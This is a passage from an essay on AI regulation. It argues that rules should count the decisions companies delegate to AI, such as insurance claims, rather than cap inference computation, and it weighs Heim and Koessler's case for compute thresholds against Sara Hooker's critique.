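The regulator could drop the proxy and require people to settle at least nine in ten claims. Cheaper inference would not loosen that rule. EU law already contains a measure of use that doesn't depend on computation. When the Commission considers whether a model poses systemic risk, one of its criteria is the model's reach, which it presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. However, this threshold counts customers and doesn't measure what they delegate.

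Counting decisions is most practical where companies already keep a file on each one, as they do for insurance claims and loans. The company would have to record who decided each case, and it could cheat by having clerks sign whatever the model drafted. An inspector could compare the number of decisions with the hours worked. If a claim takes a person 20 minutes, 900,000 claims take 300,000 hours, the work of about 170 full-time staff. If an insurer reported that many claims with only 20 clerks, they would have had a little over two minutes for each. Clerks with enough time could still sign without checking, so the inspector could also plant mistakes in some of the model's drafts and count how many the clerks caught.

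Longer projects are harder to count. An agent that runs a software project for a month makes thousands of choices, and the company could report them as one task or as thousands. Counting the staff that AI replaces is also difficult, because jobs disappear for many reasons and a new company that used AI from the start would have no record of replacing anybody.

Measuring computation could still help the regulator check the count. If the insurer reports that its model settled 100,000 claims, the regulator would expect the model to have used about 10^21 FLOP. A reading of 10^22 would be a reason to inspect. This check also becomes less reliable as efficiency improves. After two years of threefold gains, the model could settle all million claims with about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, close to what the regulator originally expected for 100,000. The regulator would have to keep updating its estimate, but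 the legal limit would stay at one claim in ten even if the estimate was wrong.

### Computation as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend a similar role for computation in the rules on training. They accept that it is a crude guide to risk. But it is easy to estimate early and to verify, so they argue that it is the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the regulator, test the model and take precautions. The test results then determine which safeguards are necessary, and the developer can drop the rest.

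Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise the threshold as well as reasons to lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because a model trained with less computation can now be just as capable. But it also brings more start-ups and universities within reach of any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Regulators might also raise it if research showed that models were safer than they had feared, or if society became better at coping with misuse. Heim and Koessler want officials to consider an update at least every couple of months. At the central rate, an inference limit loosens by about 20% in two months, so reviewing it that often would keep the error small if each review led to a cut.

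In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training computation is a good proxy for risk and warned that fixed thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that she identified real problems, but say she gave too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, which is to serve as a filter. Some errors are acceptable in a filter, because a harmless model that crosses the threshold gets some unnecessary testing and can then be exempted from the stricter rules.

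The defence applies to inference only if crossing the threshold leads to further scrutiny. A government could require any company that uses more than 10^21 FLOP a year to report which decisions its models make, and then regulate those decisions. A hard cap restricts companies without that scrutiny, and Heim and Koessler say that computation alone should generally not decide which restrictions apply. They allow an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few large companies. That exception might cover a cap on AI developers' own research but not one on ordinary insurers. The evidence is also weaker for inference. Experiments show that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, but a company that uses more inference has not necessarily delegated more important decisions.

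Hooker's warning about obsolescence applies more strongly to a cap on use than to a training threshold. A training threshold that nobody updates still catches the largest new models as long as developers keep increasing the size of their training runs, but an inference cap that nobody updates lets companies do more of the same work every year. Her doubts about compute as a proxy for risk also apply, since refusing a mortgage takes far less computation than summarizing a court file. A rule that counts mortgage decisions directly avoids both problems.
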